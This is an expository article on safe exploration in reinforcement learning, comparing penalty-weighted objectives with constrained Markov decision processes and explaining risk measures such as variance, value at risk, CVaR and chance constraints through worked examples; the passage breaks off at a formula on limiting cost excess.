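# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: risk as a constraint or as part of the objective

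## Reward, cost and the two ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores how the task is going, and shifts towards the actions that score better. Some of the actions it tries may break things or hurt people. Safe exploration is the branch of reinforcement learning concerned with keeping that harm acceptable, both while the agent learns and afterwards. The two broad approaches are to subtract the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the score that the agent maximises, or to record the harm separately and set a limit on it. They are interchangeable in some problems but lead to different behaviour in others, and researchers still disagree about which to prefer.

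### States, actions and returns

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of practice environments for this kind of learning. In one of them, a simulated robot has to reach a goal area on a floor with dangerous patches. The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next: where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and where the goal and the dangerous patches lie. The *action* is what the robot does at that moment, such as turning or driving forward. A new state follows, in general partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, the number it gets at each step for doing its task. In this environment, the agent gets a bonus for moving towards the goal and another for arriving.

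A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Many policies always take the same action in the same state, but a *randomised policy* chooses its action at random in at least one state. In a small test problem in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, the cautious starting policy stays where it is with probability 0.8 and moves on with probability 0.2. Randomised policies become important when the problem includes a limit on harm.

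One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it. Many researchers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much as one now. Since chance plays a part, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes, and the usual yardstick is the average. For a policy π,

J_r(π) = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …]

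where r_t is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over all the ways an episode can go. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent looks for the policy with the highest J_r. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from state to state together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

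The agent does not know those probabilities at first, so it has to learn which actions earn reward by trying them, including some that turn out badly. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that currently looks best. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most exploration methods ignore how dangerous an action is, and that random exploration can lead the agent into states where it damages itself or injures others.

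Unsafe exploration matters little in a simulator, where a robot that crashes can start again. When Ray and colleagues wrote, most of the field's successes relied on simulators. They expected training to move into the real world for tasks involving people or very complex systems, which are hard to simulate well. Their examples of what could then go wrong include a robot that injures someone, a controller that damages a power grid and a question-answering system that misleads a person in a medical emergency. Drug trials have always had this problem, because nobody knows how toxic a dose is to patients until some have taken it, however good the laboratory work.

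### A weight or a threshold

The robot's reward leaves the dangerous patches out. A robot that drives straight through them earns as much as one that goes round, and probably sooner. To bring the harm in, designers define a *cost*, a separate number that records harm at each step. Often it is a plain yes or no. In Safety Gym the cost is by default 1 at a step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the cost in *Safety Modulation* (2025), a more recent paper on training methods, is likewise 1 when a safety violation occurs. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, with an average

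J_c(π) = E[c_0 + γ·c_1 + γ²·c_2 + …]

so that every policy now has two numbers to its name. If one policy had both the highest J_r and the lowest J_c, there would be nothing to discuss. Usually none does, and the designer has to say how the two numbers should bear on each other.

The first way is a *composite objective*, a single quantity in which benefit and risk are already together:

maximise J_r(π) − w·J_c(π)

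The *weight* w, or penalty coefficient, is a number the designer chooses to convert cost into units of reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. With w = 50, one collision is as bad as failing to deliver fifty parcels.

Combining reward and cost into one signal is attractive in practice because the learning algorithm need not change. The designer gives the agent r_t − w·c_t instead of r_t at every step, and the agent maximises it like any other reward. This works because expectation is linear. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the value of the combined signal splits exactly into the value of the reward and the weighted value of the cost, provided that both use the same discount factor. To compare its constrained method with UCRL2, an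 older algorithm that takes one reward and no constraints, *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* gives UCRL2 the reward minus a multiple of the cost.

The second way keeps the two numbers apart:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The *threshold* d is the highest cost that the constraint allows, which the designer sets in units of cost alone. For the delivery robot, with no discounting, d = 0.1 means an average of at most one collision in ten episodes, however many more parcels the robot could deliver by colliding more often. A policy that meets the constraint is *feasible*, and the problem is feasible if at least one such policy exists, which may not be the case if d is too low. A problem can have several costs, each with its own threshold, and a feasible policy must meet all of the constraints. Researchers call a sequential problem with one reward to maximise and one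 or more costs to keep within thresholds a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, and usually cite Altman (1999) for the theory.

García and Fernández covered both forms in their 2015 survey, one under weighted sums of return and risk and the other under constrained criteria. Researchers have since leaned towards the constraint. In 2019, Ray and colleagues called the CMDP the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning, and in 2025 the problem statement in *Safety Modulation* described it as the typical way to frame safe reinforcement learning. This tells us more about the habits of researchers who label their work as safety than about which formula is right for a given problem.

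To pick w, a designer has to know how many parcels avoiding a collision is worth, and learns only after training how many collisions the resulting policy causes. Picking d instead requires knowing how many collisions are tolerable, and the designer learns only afterwards how many parcels were given up for the last collision avoided. In some fields, people have a defensible figure for either w or d but can only guess at the other.

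### Two meanings of risk

Both formulas contain J_c, which is an average. A policy can satisfy J_c ≤ d and still go far over d in a particular episode if costs in other episodes are low enough to compensate. Whether this counts as risky depends on the definition of risk, and the literature uses at least two.

Risk can mean expected harm, which is the average damage a policy does, recorded as a separate cost. It can also mean the spread of possible outcomes, or the tail of bad ones. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) refers to the tail when it describes taking risk into account as "increased awareness of events of small probability and high consequences".

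Suppose a steady policy costs exactly 1 in every episode, while an erratic policy costs 0 in 99% of episodes and 100 in the remaining 1%. Both have a mean cost of 1, so if they also earn the same reward, both formulas above rank them equally, whatever the weight or threshold. Other summaries of the costs differ between the two policies, but they don't always favor the one a reader would expect.

| Summary of the cost per episode | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
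|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 99 |
| Chance of a cost above 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Level that the cost stays at or below with 95% probability | 1 | 0 |
| Mean over the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. For the erratic policy, it is 0.99 × (0 − 1)² + 0.01 × (100 − 1)² = 99. Variance picks out the erratic policy here, but it measures only spread, so a policy that cost 60 in every episode would have a variance of 0. Unusually low costs also raise the variance, just as unusually high ones do, which makes it an odd way to judge a policy when the concern is harm.

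The *chance of exceeding a level* suits cases with a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, such as whether a robot hits an obstacle. Engineers call a limit on this chance a chance constraint. Which policy comes out worse depends heavily on where the line is. With the line at 10, the erratic policy is worse because it exceeds the line in 1% of episodes and the steady policy never does. Lowering the line to 0.5 reverses the ranking, since the steady policy now exceeds it every time and the erratic one still does so only 1% of the time. The measure also doesn't reflect how far an episode goes over the line. If the rare cost rose from 100 to 10,000, the chance of exceeding 10 would still be 1%.

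The fourth row of the table instead fixes the probability and reports the corresponding level, known in finance as *value at risk*. At 95%, the erratic policy has a value at risk of 0, better than the steady policy's 1, because its catastrophe is too rare to affect this measure. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, partly defend leaving out the extreme tail, since doing so gives more stable estimates when nobody has a good model of it. But they also warn that value at risk can accept gambles with a very small chance of an extremely high loss, such as the erratic policy.

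*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average outcome over a specified worst fraction of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced it to keep large losses out of investment portfolios. Among the worst 5% of the erratic policy's episodes, one fifth cost 100 and the rest cost 0, because all the policy's other episodes cost 0. The CVaR is therefore 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20.

That filling-up step is easy to get wrong. Many papers define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or above the value at risk, which is correct when the outcome varies continuously. Here the value at risk is 0, every episode costs at least 0, and the shortcut gives back the plain mean of 1. Averaging only the outcomes strictly above it gives 100. As Sarykalin and colleagues explain, the general definition splits the lump of probability that sits at the boundary and counts only the part that falls inside the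 worst 5%. An equivalent formula, which Chow and colleagues use, does the splitting automatically. For a cost Z and the worst 5%,

CVaR = the minimum over all numbers ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / 0.05 }

With ν = 0 the erratic policy gives 0 + 1/0.05 = 20, and any other ν gives more. (Papers also disagree on notation: some write this case with α = 0.95 and others with α = 0.05. Stating the fraction in words avoids the muddle.)

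The designer also has to choose the fraction. The erratic policy's CVaR is 100 over the worst 1% of episodes, 2 over the worst half, and equal to the mean over all of them. A small fraction is also hard to estimate from experience. An agent that has run the erratic policy for 100 episodes has a 37% chance of never having seen the bad outcome, in which case it would have recorded no cost.

A tail measure can go into either formula. A designer can maximise J_r minus w times the CVaR of the cost, or can require that CVaR to stay below a threshold, as Chow and colleagues do. With a threshold of 5 on the mean cost, both policies are feasible, but with the same threshold on the mean over the worst 5%, only the steady policy is. The choice between weight and threshold is therefore separate from the choice between mean and tail.

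It also matters whether a risk measure covers the tail of the return or of the cost. Much of the work that García and Fernández survey defines risk in terms of the return, because even the policy with the best average return may do badly in some episodes. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the cost instead. Ray and colleagues object to applying risk measures to the return from a single fixed reward, because this mixes up doing the task badly with doing harm. The objection seems right for the delivery robot, since a low return may mean that it was slow or that it did harm. It has less force for an investor, for whom losing money is both the failure and the harm.

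### Three doses

A medical example with invented numbers illustrates both formulas. A doctor can give a patient one of three doses of a drug. The reward is 1 if the drug helps, and the cost is 1 if the patient suffers a serious toxic effect; otherwise each is 0. Each patient gets one dose, so an episode has one step, there is nothing to discount, and J_r and J_c are the probabilities of benefit and serious toxicity.

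| Dose | Probability of benefit (J_r) | Probability of toxicity (J_c) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The constrained problem is to find the policy with the highest probability of benefit among those whose probability of toxicity is at most the threshold, 0.25. The composite problem is to maximise benefit minus w times toxicity, where the doctor must choose the weight w. A policy may be randomised, in which case its benefit and toxicity are averages. For example, tossing a fair coin between the low and the medium dose gives a benefit of 0.375 and a toxicity of 0.125. Whether some weight always leads to the same choice as the threshold is less obvious than the table suggests.

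CVaR does not help choose between these doses. Each dose causes toxicity in at least 5% of patients, so the mean cost over the worst 5% of patients is 1 for all three.

Both formulas evaluate a single fixed policy, but an agent's policy changes as it learns. A trial could give its first twenty patients the high dose, causing the toxic effect in eight of them on average, and still settle on a dose well under the toxicity threshold. Ray and colleagues therefore measure both the final policy's cost and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps.

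## Risk as a term in the objective

A composite objective fixes in advance how much benefit offsets a given amount of harm. Two policies with the same score are equally good under that objective, even if they look very different to the people nearby, so the quickest way to see what the objective permits is to look for policies that tie.

### Penalties for harmful events

The most common form is the weighted sum J_r − w·J_c, with a cost of 1 for each harmful event. Without discounting, an agent with this objective is indifferent between a 1% chance of a harmful event and a certain loss of w/100 in reward. It is also indifferent between ten collisions in one episode and one collision in each of ten episodes.

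An agent receives no penalty for anything outside the definition of the penalized event. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, points out that a penalty for collisions alone gives a near miss the same score as a drive with plenty of room. Some designs increase the penalty with the car's speed at impact, which separates a scrape from a serious crash but still doesn't penalize a near miss.

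Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, penalise the probability of ever reaching an *error state*, a dangerous state that ends the episode, such as an explosion in a chemical plant. Their objective is

maximise ξ·V(π) − ρ(π)

where V is the expected return, ρ is the probability of ending in an error state, and ξ is a weight on the return. At ξ = 0 the agent only minimises risk, and as ξ grows the return takes over. One extra percentage point of risk ties with 0.01/ξ of expected return.

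This objective is equivalent to the fixed penalty as long as the same discount factor applies to return and risk. An episode can enter an error state at most once, so the probability of entering one equals the expected number of entries. Dividing the objective by ξ therefore gives the fixed penalty, with w = 1/ξ. In a small grid world with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, Geibel and Wysotzki's search for a good ξ stopped at 0.64, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6.

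Since one cannot tell in advance how much risk a given weight will leave, they raised ξ step by step until the risk passed a chosen threshold. Later algorithms that adjust a penalty during training use a similar approach.

### Penalties for an unpredictable return

Other objectives have no separate cost and treat risk as the possibility that the return R is low by chance. A coin toss that pays 0 or 10 is enough to show how three of them differ.

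*Mean minus variance* comes from the theory of investment portfolios:

maximise E[R] − k·Var(R)

The agent is indifferent between an erratic policy and a steady one whose return is lower than the erratic policy's mean by k times its variance. The coin toss, which pays 10 or 0, has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with k = 0.3 it scores −2.5. The agent would therefore choose a certain loss of 2 over a toss that cannot lose, because the variance term penalizes the chance of winning 10 as much as the chance of winning nothing.

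*Exponential utility* avoids that absurdity:

maximise (1/β)·log E[exp(β·R)]

A negative β makes the agent cautious. When returns vary little, the formula is approximately the mean minus |β|/2 times the variance, so β = −0.6 corresponds to k = 0.3. The coin toss now scores 1.15, so the agent is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 1.15. The score always lies between the worst and the best outcome. Adding the same amount to every outcome does not change the agent's choices, so its caution does not depend on how much it already has.

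With *CVaR of the return* as the objective, the agent maximises its average return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

maximise, over policies and numbers ν, ν − E[max(ν − R, 0)]/α

For α = 5%, the coin toss, a guaranteed payoff of 0, and a toss that pays 0 or 1,000 all score 0, because the agent is indifferent to outcomes better than its worst 5%.

All three are harder to train for than a fixed penalty. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) explain in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that classical algorithms rely on linear equations for the value of a state, and that risk-sensitive objectives are not linear.

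A more serious problem for safety is that harm can be perfectly predictable. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. On the short route, it delivers exactly 20 parcels a day and hits one pedestrian. On the long route, it delivers 18 or 20 parcels with equal probability and hits nobody. The reward counts only parcels.

| Objective | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 20 | 19 |
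| Mean minus variance (k = 0.3) | 20 | 18.7 |
| Exponential utility (β = −0.6) | 20 | 18.7 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 20 | 18 |
| Mean minus 5 per collision | 15 | 19 |

Every objective that penalises variability chooses the short route, and by a wider margin than the plain mean does. Caution about the return makes the robot more attached to the route on which it hits someone every day. A fixed penalty of anything over 1 per collision reverses the choice. (A designer can also subtract the penalty first and then apply one of the risk measures to what remains, which covers both harm and bad luck.)

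Geibel and Wysotzki encountered a version of this in process control. Their agent sets the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. It loses reward whenever the outflow differs from 0.8, and the tank's level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that always chooses 0.8 gets a return of exactly 0 in every run, which is the best possible return and has no variance, but the tank gradually fills. With the paper's inflow figures, the level averages 0.74 after four steps and is already over the limit in about 30% of runs. When Geibel and Wysotzki tried an established method with an adjustable aversion to bad returns, it settled on the constant outflow, and changing the aversion made no difference. Their own controller kept the chance of a violation to 10% by deviating slightly from 0.8.

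The fault lies in what the formula measures, and exponential utility can serve safety when someone applies it to the harm. Lin and colleagues do this for a system that should never leave a set of safe states. Let d_t be the probability that the next state is still safe, given the present state and action. The chance of surviving many steps depends on the product of these probabilities, and a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms. The long-run survival rate is therefore

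λ = limit, as n grows, of (1/n)·log E[exp(log d_0 + … + log d_(n−1))]

where E averages over runs of a modified process that never leaves the safe set. If the chance of leaving is 1% at every step, λ is log 0.99, or about −0.01. One controller maximises λ on the assumption that the other, which looks after the task, will do its worst. The score contains no task reward, so a steady harm has nowhere to hide.

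### Choosing the weight

Designers of driving rewards commonly set the collision penalty by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose checking the penalty by finding the crash probability at which the reward makes driving and staying parked equally good, then asking whether anyone would accept that probability. If a completed trip earns 10, a crash earns −100 and staying parked earns 0, the two options are equal at one crash in eleven trips, even though the penalty is ten times the value of the trip. Under even the most cautious of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could analyse in this way, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

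Designers can also run the same calculation backwards to turn a stated preference into a weight. If people would accept one crash in a million trips, the penalty in this example has to be about 10 million. Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing the whole reward in money, which would let designers use valuations from elsewhere. But passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians will not give the same answer, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward serves such a group well.

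A weight that matches people's preferences can still be hard to learn from. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, warn that low collision penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. They did not test different penalties, but the rewards in their maze show how this happens. The agent earns 10 for reaching a target and loses 10 for falling into a hole or touching the edge, and either outcome ends the episode. At each of up to 100 steps, it also loses 0.01 plus 0.01 times its distance from the target. If the target is 1 unit away, an agent that stands still for the whole episode loses 2 in total.

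If we ignore the small penalty for each step, setting off is better than standing still only if the probability of success p satisfies 10p − 10(1 − p) > −2, which means p above 0.4. A beginner that succeeds one time in five does better to stay put, but then it stops gathering the experience that would have raised p. If the penalty for falling is 100, the agent should move only if its success rate is above 89%. If the penalty is 1, it should move even if it is certain to fail, because falling into the hole at once gives a return of −1 and waiting gives −2.

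The usual way to choose penalty weights is to train with many and keep the best. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a navigation task of the kind found in video games. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy from running out 99% of the time. Each type of lapse had its own penalty. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

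| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker hardly interfered with the task, so all seven weights met that requirement. Lava lay in the agent's way, and with most pairs of weights the agent either broke a requirement or navigated badly. The experiment can't quite show that no good triple of weights exists, since a training algorithm may fail to find the best policy for a good objective. The designer has much the same problem either way, and outside a simulator every one of those runs would have put the agent in real lava.

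Searching over models that are already trained takes less compute. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of eight fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000. The selection rule, set in advance, was to choose the weight with the fewest violations among those whose return was not clearly below the return with no penalty. On CarGoal, a driving task, no tested weight qualified, so the researchers used the smallest, 0.3.

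### A penalty that is large enough

When some state must never occur, theory can replace part of the search for the right penalty. The designer makes the penalty so large that the best trajectory ending in the bad state still scores below the worst trajectory that avoids it.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work this out for systems without chance. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Once the agent enters the bad state it stays there and receives −C at every step for ever. Some actions make the bad state unavoidable before it arrives, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop, but it then arrives within H steps. At best, an agent that takes such an action collects r_max for H steps and −C ever after:

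[r_max·(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H] / (1 − γ)

At worst, a safe agent collects r_min for ever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe total is the smaller one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C has to exceed 0.106. The agent receives this penalty at every step forever, so it is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 on entry. With H = 100, the equivalent single penalty is 173.

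Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, spread the penalty over the approach to the bad state. They train a classifier to estimate the probability p_t that the present state and action lead to an unsafe state, and subtract λ·p_t from the reward at every step. Here H is the length of the whole unsafe trajectory, and T is the number of steps before the predicted risk passes a level η. Over H steps, an unsafe trajectory can out-earn a safe one by at most (r_max − r_min)(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). From step T onwards it pays at least λη per step, which adds up to λη·γ^T·(1 − γ^(H−T))/(1 − γ). The penalty outweighs the gain if

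λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / [η·γ^T·(1 − γ^(H−T))]

Zhang and Guo estimate T by assuming that the predicted risk rises linearly from its starting value p_0 to 1, so T is (η − p_0)/(1 − p_0) times H, rounded down. With their η of 0.9, p_0 = 0 and γ = 0.99, the smallest sufficient λ is as follows.

| Length H of the unsafe trajectory | Reward range 1 | Reward range 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.6 | 116 |
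| 100 | 18.2 | 182 |
| 500 | 257 | 2,570 |
| 1,000 | 14,900 | 149,000 |

The bound is proportional to the reward range. It grows with the horizon only because of discounting. The extra reward starts at the first step, while the heavy penalties fall in the last tenth of the trajectory, where discounting shrinks them most. Without discounting, the bound would be about 11 for every length in the table. Zhang and Guo's algorithm raises λ whenever an unsafe episode implies a higher bound, so an agent that survives longer before failing faces a larger penalty.

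The straight line is assumed for convenience. If the risk jumps only at the last step, as when a child runs into the road, the bound for H = 100 rises from 18 to about 190. The comparison also stops at step H, so when rewards can be negative, the bound doesn't count what a safe agent goes on to lose after an unsafe agent's episode has ended. Roy and colleagues mention the same hazard with penalties in general, since an agent that keeps incurring them may learn to end the episode as soon as it can.

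Randomness is a bigger obstacle. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action is unsafe if it eventually leads to harm with probability at least p, and does so within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty C works only if q·γ^H is greater than p. By definition, q cannot exceed p, and γ^H is below 1, so the formula never gives a valid penalty. If even the careful action sometimes leads to harm, the agent must again weigh the probability of harm against reward.

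Even in a deterministic system, the bound describes the best policy after learning is over. In simulated robot tasks, Thomas and colleagues' method caused far fewer violations during training than rival model-free methods, but it still caused some. When they fixed C by hand, a larger value substantially reduced violations and slowed learning of the task.

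## Risk as a constraint: what is being bounded

Designers who cannot weigh harm against reward can limit harm instead. A limit of 5 is ambiguous until they specify whether it applies to the average over many episodes, the total in each episode or the harm at each step. A policy can satisfy one of these limits and break another, and sometimes no policy satisfies the chosen limit.

### The constrained Markov decision process

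In Altman's full model, a CMDP has the states, actions, rewards r(s, a) and discount factor γ of an ordinary Markov decision process. P(s′ given s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and each episode starts in a state drawn from a distribution ρ. The CMDP adds costs c_1, …, c_K, with thresholds d_1, …, d_K.

The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i from 1 to K

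where each J is an average over episodes that start from ρ. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, costs can have a discount factor of their own, and the choice matters for safety. With a factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts for only 37% of a collision at the start, so a policy can get under the threshold by having its collisions late.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a small CMDP is easy to solve. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write it as a linear program. Its unknowns x(s, a) are the average discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of x(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, and each cost is a similar sum, so both are linear in x. The only other requirement is that visits to each state match arrivals there:

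Σ_a x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ·Σ_{s′, a′} P(s given s′, a′)·x(s′, a′)

Dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in s. The resulting policy needs no memory of earlier states but may have to be randomised. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a single constraint, that policy therefore randomises in at most one state, where it chooses between two actions, usually with unequal probabilities.

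### From the mean to certainty

The CMDP limits the mean of C, the total cost of an episode. Other constraints limit the tail of C, the cost at each step, or C in every episode. The steady and erratic policies from earlier both have a mean cost of 1, so a limit on the mean allows both or neither, while a limit on the tail could allow only the steady one.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each step in a dangerous patch costs 1, and there is no discounting. The steady policy spends one randomly chosen step in a patch in each episode. The erratic policy avoids the patches in 99% of episodes and is stuck in one for all 100 steps in the remaining 1%.

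| Constraint | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[C] ≤ 5 | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
| Chance constraint, 5% | P(C > 5) ≤ 0.05 | Passes (0) | Passes (0.01) |
| Chance constraint, 0.5% | P(C > 5) ≤ 0.005 | Passes (0) | Fails (0.01) |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | CVaR(C) ≤ 5 | Passes (1) | Fails (20) |
| Expected cost at every step | E[c_t] ≤ 0.05 for all t | Passes (0.01) | Passes (0.01) |
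| Actual cost at every step | P(c_t ≤ 1) = 1 for all t | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
| Total cost, with certainty | P(C ≤ 5) = 1 | Passes (1) | Fails (100) |
| No cost at all, with certainty | P(C = 0) = 1 | Fails (1) | Fails (100) |

The constraints in the table don't quite run in order of strictness, though people often present them that way. Both limits on single steps allow the erratic policy, while CVaR, higher in the table, excludes it. A limit on the actual cost of each step would also exclude the erratic policy if its cost of 100 came from one crash. Single-step limits suit harm that has a natural maximum at each moment, such as speed on a road, but they miss harm that builds up in small amounts.

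The two chance constraints differ only in the probability they permit. To exclude a catastrophe that happens in 1% of episodes, the limit has to be below 1% and cover the whole episode. Wachi and colleagues define a *joint* chance constraint as a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode. If a designer instead allowed a 1% chance of violation at each of 100 steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 63%.

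### Which limits imply which

If the total cost never exceeds d, then its mean and CVaR are at most d and its chance of exceeding d is zero. A CVaR constraint is the next strictest. The survey by Wachi and colleagues does not cover CVaR constraints, but this ranking follows from the definition. The mean over the worst 5% of episodes is at least the mean over all of them, so a CVaR limit of d keeps the overall mean at or below d. It also keeps the chance of exceeding d below 5%, since otherwise the worst 5% of episodes would all exceed d, and so would their mean.

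A limit on the mean cost and a chance constraint with the same threshold don't imply each other. A policy with a cost of 10,000 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest satisfies the 5% chance constraint in the table, but its mean cost is 100. Limiting the mean gives only a loose bound on the chance of a high cost. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a nonnegative cost reaches a level x is at most the mean divided by x. A designer limiting only the mean would have to set the threshold at 0.25 to guarantee that the chance of exceeding 5 stays below 5%.

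Joint chance constraints are difficult to handle directly, so researchers often replace them with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. The replacement is safe because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of them (Boole's inequality). Wachi and colleagues call it a *conservative approximation*, meaning that every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint. It can be very conservative. The erratic policy enters a patch in only 1% of episodes, so it satisfies a 5% chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, which is 20 times the replacement's limit of 0.05. The two constraints are equivalent when the first violation ends the episode, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's model.

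A limit on the total can also become a limit on each step if the agent keeps an account of what it has spent. Let η_t be the budget left at step t:

η_0 = d, and η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t)/γ

The discounted total cost stays within d exactly when the cost at every step is at most the remaining budget, η_t. The agent can observe the costs it incurs, so it can include η_t in its state and rule out any action whose cost might exceed it.

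Wachi and colleagues apply the same step to averages, and conclude that a limit on the expected total cost is a special case of limits on the expected cost at each step. The result is limited because the thresholds in their proof depend on the policy. Fixed thresholds cannot, in general, accept exactly the policies that satisfy a limit on the total. Suppose an episode has two steps and the limit on the expected total is 1. A policy with costs of 1 and then 0 satisfies the limit, as does one with costs of 0 and then 1. Fixed thresholds that accept both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also accept a policy with a cost of 1 at both steps, whose total of 2 exceeds the limit.

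### Whose cost, and which cost

An average over episodes is often an average over people. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are frail, and a dosing policy causes serious toxicity in 45% of frail patients and 5% of the others. The overall rate is 25%, which meets a threshold of 0.25, even though the rate for frail patients is well above it. Applying the same threshold separately to each type of patient would rule the policy out.

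Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend this idea from starting states to everything that can happen afterwards. Their constraint is

V_c(h) ≤ θ(s_t) for every history h that the policy can produce

where V_c(h) is the expected discounted cost from now on, given the history h, and θ(s_t) is a threshold for the current state. An ordinary CMDP limits the average only from the start, so low costs early on can make up for high costs later.

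In one example, an episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3. There, action a does nothing, and action b gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost threshold is 0 for state 1 and 1 for the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state can never choose b, because some of the cost would fall on episodes that started in state 1. A policy that also depends on the starting state can choose b only after state 2, for an expected reward of γ/2. Choosing between a and b with a fair coin in state 3 gives the same expected reward and the same expected cost of γ/2. An ordinary CMDP therefore does not distinguish the two policies, although under the coin toss half of the expected cost falls on episodes that started in state 1, where the threshold is 0.

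This protection requires a policy with memory. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow. With memory, the problem can be solved efficiently if the designer accepts a small error in both the reward and the limits. Their algorithm stores only the reward and cost that the rest of the episode should deliver, rather than the whole history.

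Even a separate limit for every patient and every history applies to an expectation. A patient either suffers the toxic effect or does not, and if the threshold of 0.25 applied to the cost that actually occurs, all three doses in the earlier example would fail, since each harms somebody. Limits on actual cost make more sense when cost accumulates gradually and the agent can stop in time, as with fuel. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, distinguishes two versions:

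almost sure: c_1 + … + c_H ≤ B in every possible episode of H steps

anytime: c_1 + … + c_t ≤ B in every possible episode and at every step t

A limit on the total cost of an episode and a limit on the running total at every step differ only if some costs are negative. For example, a car with a 50-litre tank that burns 60 litres on a trip and takes on 30 along the way has used a net 30 litres, but it may have run out of fuel before it reached the pump.

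Expected cost is a poor substitute for either. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a policy can be optimal under a limit on expected cost and still exceed the budget B by any amount, if it does so rarely enough. A cost of B/(2δ) that occurs with probability δ adds only B/2 to the mean, however small δ is. A chance constraint ignores how far an episode exceeds the budget, so the optimal policy need not limit further cost once the budget has been exceeded.

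### A limit on the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, train agents to limit the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds a budget b:

E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0

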